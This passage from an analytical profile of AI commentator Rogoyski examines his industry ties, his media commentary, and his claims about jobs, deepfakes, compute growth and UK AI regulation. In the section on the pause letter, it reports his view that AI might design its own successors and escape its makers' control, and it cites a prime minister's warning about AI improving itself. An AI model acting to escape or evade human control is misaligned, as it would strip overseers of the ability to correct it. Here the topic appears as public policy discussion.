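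He expected this business to face a lot of disruption. The pandemic had brought online teaching forward by years, perhaps decades, so Surrey might soon compete with universities in China, India and the United States as well as nearby ones. Employers were also becoming less interested in the wider experience of a degree. Some wanted to recruit people earlier and train them through very short courses, with just enough material for the job. He thought AI would change education further, by assisting with teaching and perhaps influencing its direction.

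Rogoyski did not say whether he thought turning students into customers was good or bad for them. A few minutes earlier he had called putting profit before people "a very corrosive thing to do", but he was talking about companies and their staff. His forecast was reasonable for 2023, but he did not consider what might keep students on campus, such as laboratories, friends or wanting to leave home.

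### techUK and NatWest

His profile lists two outside advisory roles, one of them with techUK's "Management, Finance and Performance Board". This is almost certainly the body that techUK (2022) calls the Membership, Finance & Performance Board. It oversees the trade body's operations, prepares its business plan and budget, acts as a sounding board for the chief executive, and handles members' complaints that staff have not been able to resolve. It normally meets five times a year. Most of its members come from techUK's member companies and senior staff, but it can add other people for their expertise, which might be how Rogoyski came to advise it.

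Before that, he held a more senior position on techUK's Main Board. The organisation's members elected him in July 2019, while he was innovation director at Roke, for a term ending in July 2022, according to techUK (2019). The Main Board is techUK's legal board of directors. It sets the organisation's strategy and main policy priorities, and part of its job is to promote members' interests. He had been involved with techUK since at least 2008, when he started its cyber security group.

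It is not clear whether he served the full term. He left Roke well before July 2022, and the 2022 rules require a director to stay at the member company. That requirement may not have applied to him, because the rules must have changed after he was elected. The 2022 rules reserve elected seats for people from small and medium-sized companies, but one of the others elected in 2019 was the UK president of CGI, a large company. He does not appear in techUK's *Our board*, a 2026 list of Main Board members.

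The other role is with the Technology Advisory Board of NatWest Group, a large British bank. The only evidence for this role is Rogoyski's own profile, which does not say what the board does. The board's name suggests that it gives the bank outside advice on technology. A separate Group Technology, Innovation and Simplification Committee oversees how the bank uses technology and data. NatWest Group lists non-executive directors as the members of that committee, and Rogoyski is not one of them.

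The profile describes both roles in the present tense and gives no dates. It also calls an institute launched in 2021 "new", so he may have left one or both roles since he wrote it.

These ties are relevant when he comments on technology companies. techUK has 1,142 members and gets most of its revenue from them (techUK, 2026). Executives from Microsoft and SAP were on its Main Board when he joined. NatWest uses technology more than it sells it, but it has an interest in how the government regulates AI in banking, including the mortgage decisions he used as an example of the black box problem. His main job may matter more than either role, because he is paid to build good relationships with companies, possibly including some that journalists ask him about.

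None of this amounts to misconduct, and people who advise industry often know more about it than those who don't. He still criticised technology companies in the 2023 interview, telling Sharpe that Microsoft might have over-extended itself by pushing AI products so aggressively, and that people should be held accountable for mistakes and negligence in AI development.

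## How he became a regular commentator on AI

Rogoyski was already talking to reporters about AI in late 2017, while still at CGI. The Ottawa Business Journal quoted him in an article about companies using machine learning to spot intruders on their networks. The article is undated, but Adriano (2017) summarised what looks like the same reporting in *AI can help improve cybersecurity, experts say* on 8 December.

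CGI said its average client had barely begun to consider using AI for security. Rogoyski thought this still put such clients ahead of most hackers, who wanted to steal data with the cheapest tools possible. In his view, stronger defences might eventually force hackers to adopt AI too.

Hackers did adopt AI, though price may have mattered more than Rogoyski expected. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models.

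### ChatGPT and the routes to the press

In 2017 Rogoyski was a cyber security executive who commented on that field. AI became his main subject with the press after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He told Sharpe in the Archives of IT interview that the release was a tipping point partly because anyone could now try an advanced AI system. People realised for the first time that AI might take their job, or help them do it faster. Newsrooms needed people to explain a technical story that nearly all their readers cared about.

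Rogoyski suited journalists because his title includes both "director" and "AI", he works for a university rather than a company selling chatbots, and his job is to deal with outsiders. He also explains things with simple examples. To show Sharpe that an image generator can make something new, he imagined asking one for a hamster in a pink party hat carrying a suitcase, which he was sure nobody had ever drawn.

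Rogoyski went on to claim that large language models were coming to understand the structure of human communication in a way that people had not yet managed. The example of a hamster with luggage doesn't support that claim, because it only shows that a model can combine things it has seen separately.

His comments reach journalists in at least two ways. The university's press office publishes some of them on its website, with a phone number for calls outside office hours. One comment from 2025 is entirely in quotation marks, so a reporter can quote from it without speaking to him.

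The other route is the Science Media Centre, a London charity that collects experts' reactions to science stories and sends them to journalists. Many newsrooms receive the same comments, so several articles quoting him may come from one email.

The Science Media Centre also asks its experts to declare their interests. Its *expert reaction to survey of tech experts on concerns of AI deepfakes* (2024) includes a comment from Rogoyski and a note that nobody replied to this request. He may have missed the message. A journalist would look in a declaration for his advisory roles with techUK and NatWest, if he still held them. Without one, the journalist would have had to find his university profile.

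Introductions can also make him sound more like a researcher than he is. AXSChat's podcast episode *Democratizing AI for an Inclusive Society*, for example, says he brings "the weight of the University of Surrey's three decades of AI research".

### Google's Bard and the chatbot race

In February 2023 Google unveiled Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, with promotional material that showed it answering a question about the James Webb space telescope. According to Digital Trends, Bard listed three discoveries and got the third wrong, crediting the telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, which the Very Large Telescope had taken in 2004. Milmo (2023), in *What did you just say?*, reported that shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost more than $100 billion in value amid fears that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, a key backer of OpenAI.

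Rogoyski discussed this kind of mistake a month later in a commentary for the university. He wrote that chatbots were producing "quite plausible nonsense", and that part of the problem was how believable the text was. His example was Galactica, a language model for scientific writing that Meta withdrew after less than a week. Bard's answer fits his description well, because it was fluent and on topic, and Google had put it in an advertisement without noticing the mistake.

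On 29 March 2023, the day before the Archives of IT interview, Rogoyski was asked whether Google was at risk because people did not see it as a leader in AI. He thought Microsoft was probably in more danger, because it might not be able to deliver what it had promised at a price customers could afford. He imagined a company's private information ending up on the internet through Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and customers asking why Microsoft had backed an immature product so heavily. He thought Amazon's silence might be sensible.

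Rogoyski's answer was more careful than the reaction of investors, who sold Alphabet's shares. Google is still one of the three companies with the strongest public models in late 2026, so investors could learn little from the Bard episode about which companies would lead in AI. But Rogoyski was describing a risk to Microsoft and did not say how likely it was.

### Jobs, graduates and exams

Rogoyski's March commentary was mainly about work. In *Why we shouldn't worry about AI taking our jobs (yet)* (Rogoyski, 2023), he asked whether ChatGPT and similar systems would displace human workers and answered, "Probably not, at least in the short term."

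His main reason was that the systems made too many mistakes. A media company using an AI writer would still need a human editor to avoid embarrassing itself. Artists were also suing over the use of their work to train image generators. Some writers had started using ChatGPT for first drafts and editing the results, which he took as a sign that people would adapt. But he said "all bets are off" if developers achieved artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking.

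He was more worried about misuse, such as malware and cloned voices. He wrote that trolls and scammers were cloning people's voices with VALL-E within days, which appears to be wrong, because Microsoft had not released VALL-E to the public. The abuse that newspapers reported that January involved a tool from a start-up called ElevenLabs. He also said OpenAI's new program for detecting AI-written text might help, but OpenAI withdrew it that July because it was not accurate enough.

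By September 2025 he was more worried about jobs, especially for young people. In *AI's growing impact on jobs and the coming talent void*, Rogoyski (2025) responded to a Microsoft study of which occupations generative AI affects most. He accepted its broad finding that physical jobs such as nursing were safest and knowledge workers were most exposed. But he thought such studies were "one-dimensional", because they compare AI with a job as it is today and cannot show how the job will change. For example, AI might replace a salesperson on a simple call but help them understand the customer in a complicated sale.

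He then argued that companies were taking an "AI dividend", an immediate saving from not hiring graduates. He said this would create a "talent void" later, because nobody would have trained the next generation of experts. He asked how anyone could become an editor without having had to write.

That question raises a problem for his 2023 commentary, in which he suggested that people could keep their jobs if AI wrote first drafts and experienced humans checked them. If people learn to edit by writing first drafts, this arrangement would stop training new editors. He also warned in 2025 that people who rely on a machine's conclusions gradually lose the ability to challenge them, so even the existing editors might get worse. He didn't mention the earlier commentary and may not have noticed the connection.

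Studies from 2026 give his first forecast mixed support:

- Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.
- The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Total headcount had not discernibly fallen.
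- Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics (November 2026), in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

His forecast of "probably not" has been fairly accurate for workers as a whole but less accurate for people starting their careers. It is hard to prove wrong because he never said how long the short term was. His 2025 view fits the American and French results better, but the Canadian result is a reason to doubt that AI explains all of the fall in hiring. It is too early to know whether companies will run short of experienced staff.

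In 2025 Rogoyski also said he thought education had moved towards rote learning, with exams that test memory, and that AI was arguably better at memorising than people. He suggested using AI as a personal tutor that could answer the silliest questions and find a student's weak points. He didn't expect universities to be run entirely by AI, because students also learn from each other and from hearing great thinkers in person. That argument is reasonable, though he works for a university and would be unlikely to say otherwise. He did not explain what should replace the exams.

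### Election deepfakes

In April 2024, Rogoyski commented for the Science Media Centre on deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images made with AI. BCS, the professional body for computing, had surveyed technology experts about the effect deepfakes might have on the coming UK general election. He said it was "almost inevitable" that people would use deepfakes in many elections that year.

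This was a safe prediction, because voters in New Hampshire had already received a robocall in January in which a fake version of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary.

He wanted politicians to promise not to use deepfakes in their campaigns, and media organisations to label AI-generated material with digital watermarks, hidden signals that software can detect. He also wanted the public to get help spotting fakes, and more money for academic research into detecting them.

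The first two proposals only work on people who are willing to cooperate. A newspaper can watermark its own AI-generated images, but someone faking a politician's voice will not add a watermark, so a recording without one could be real or fake. Teaching the public to look for flaws also has a weakness, because each generation of software produces fewer of them.

Research into detection would deal with forgers more directly, and Surrey's vision and speech centre might have expected to compete for the funding. A declaration could have mentioned that interest too, although it doesn't make the advice wrong.

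He also warned that fakery could damage trust in politicians and institutions. Such damage happens more slowly than a changed election result and is much harder to measure.

### The pause letter and loss of control

Rogoyski gave his fullest views on the dangers of AI in the Archives of IT interview, because it took place just after the publication of *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months while they and outside experts agreed on shared safety rules. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The leading companies did not pause.

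Sharpe asked whether he had signed it. "I tried to," Rogoyski said, but the servers had crashed because so many people were trying to sign. He had also found the form slightly intimidating, since it asked for his accolades, with a Nobel Prize as an example. He didn't say whether he tried again.

He described the letter as a call for a moratorium on GPT-5, and pointed out that it did not ask for an end to AI development or research. The letter did not name GPT-5, but his description was roughly accurate, because a successor to GPT-4 was the obvious system it would have stopped.

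Rogoyski said some people argued that AI might soon design itself and run away from its makers, and that we might be unable to control a system we had built. He noted that there was a lot of debate about how realistic this was and did not say he expected it to happen, but he said we should take it "very very seriously".

Rogoyski was less cautious about how a superintelligence might arise. Sharpe raised the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of an AI that makes itself far more intelligent than people. Rogoyski thought the most likely route was for each generation of AI to help design the next, until the machines became too complex for us to understand. He compared this to the computer in Douglas Adams's novels that designs its own successor. He said the resulting AI might think so differently from us that we would not recognise it as intelligent. He did not estimate when this might happen or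 how likely it was.

Rogoyski called networks designed by other networks "black boxes writ large". If he is right that AI will develop this way, the black box problem would get worse, because engineers would have even less chance of explaining how such networks work.

### The 300,000-fold figure

Rogoyski also told Sharpe that the computing power needed for a large AI model had doubled every three and a half months over the previous ten years, a 300,000-fold increase. Under Moore's law, by comparison, computing power doubled every eighteen months. Sharpe offered to call the AI trend the Rogoyski law, but Rogoyski said the work was OpenAI's.

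The numbers are inconsistent. Eighteen doublings give an increase of about 262,000 times, so a 300,000-fold increase takes slightly more than 18. At three and a half months each, that is about five years and four months. Ten years at the same rate would allow about 34 doublings, an increase of about 20 billion times.

The source is *AI and Compute*, an analysis that Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published at OpenAI in May 2018. They compared the computing used to train the largest AI systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 image recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program. The period is a little over five years, which agrees with the arithmetic. OpenAI later corrected the doubling time to 3.4 months. Rogoyski remembered both figures correctly but applied them to the ten years before his interview, which took place almost five years after the analysis was published.

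His mistake gives a better estimate for the decade than the original rate would have. A 300,000-fold rise over ten years means a doubling about every six and a half months. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the computing used for training had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

The error also makes little difference to his argument that only a few very large companies, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, could afford to build the biggest models, since either rate of growth would support it. But a reporter who copied the numbers would have printed something impossible.

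### UK regulation

The day before the interview, the British government had published a White Paper, or policy proposal, called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed no new AI regulator and no immediate legislation. Existing regulators would apply five shared principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, within their own sectors. The government might later legally require regulators to consider the principles.

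The government argued that the risk depends on what people use AI for. In its view, a chatbot that handles complaints for a clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one that helps to diagnose patients, and a medical regulator understands diagnosis better than a general AI regulator would. The government also said that laws written too early could burden companies and go out of date quickly. To keep the regulators consistent, it promised a central team to monitor risks and coordinate their work.

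Rogoyski, who said Surrey had contributed to government consultations on the subject, called the approach "misjudged". He thought the government was "kicking the can down the road" by handing the problem to the regulators and possibly not making them act on it for years. His larger objection was that AI works across sectors. Healthcare and finance could be using the same technology, and he thought it was "a nonsense" for them to have different regulatory regimes.

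He stated this objection too strongly. Banks and hospitals both use databases, but nobody thinks medical records and mortgage files need identical rules. He was right that the EU considered regulating AI sector by sector and chose a single law, the AI Act, instead. But many of the Act's requirements also depend on what a system is for.

His argument is stronger when applied to a language model that several sectors share. If a bank and a hospital both build on one company's model, a fault in it affects both. The financial regulator can deal with the bank and the medical regulator with the hospital, but neither is clearly responsible for the company that trained the model. A central coordinating team could notice the problem but still lack the power to make the company fix it.

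He also said that Britain was out of step with Europe, the United States and China, all of which had stronger rules or were developing them. This was generous to the United States, which in March 2023 had no general federal AI law and whose main federal guidance on AI risk was voluntary.

His complaint about delay has proved more accurate. Britain still has no dedicated AI law in December 2026, although a parliamentary committee called for one in September. According to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first.

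In a statement of 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, Burnham warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Rogoyski had discussed the same possibility with Sharpe. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. An international agreement could cover the companies that train the models, something Britain's separate regulators struggle to do, but it would need the support of countries with their own AI companies to protect.
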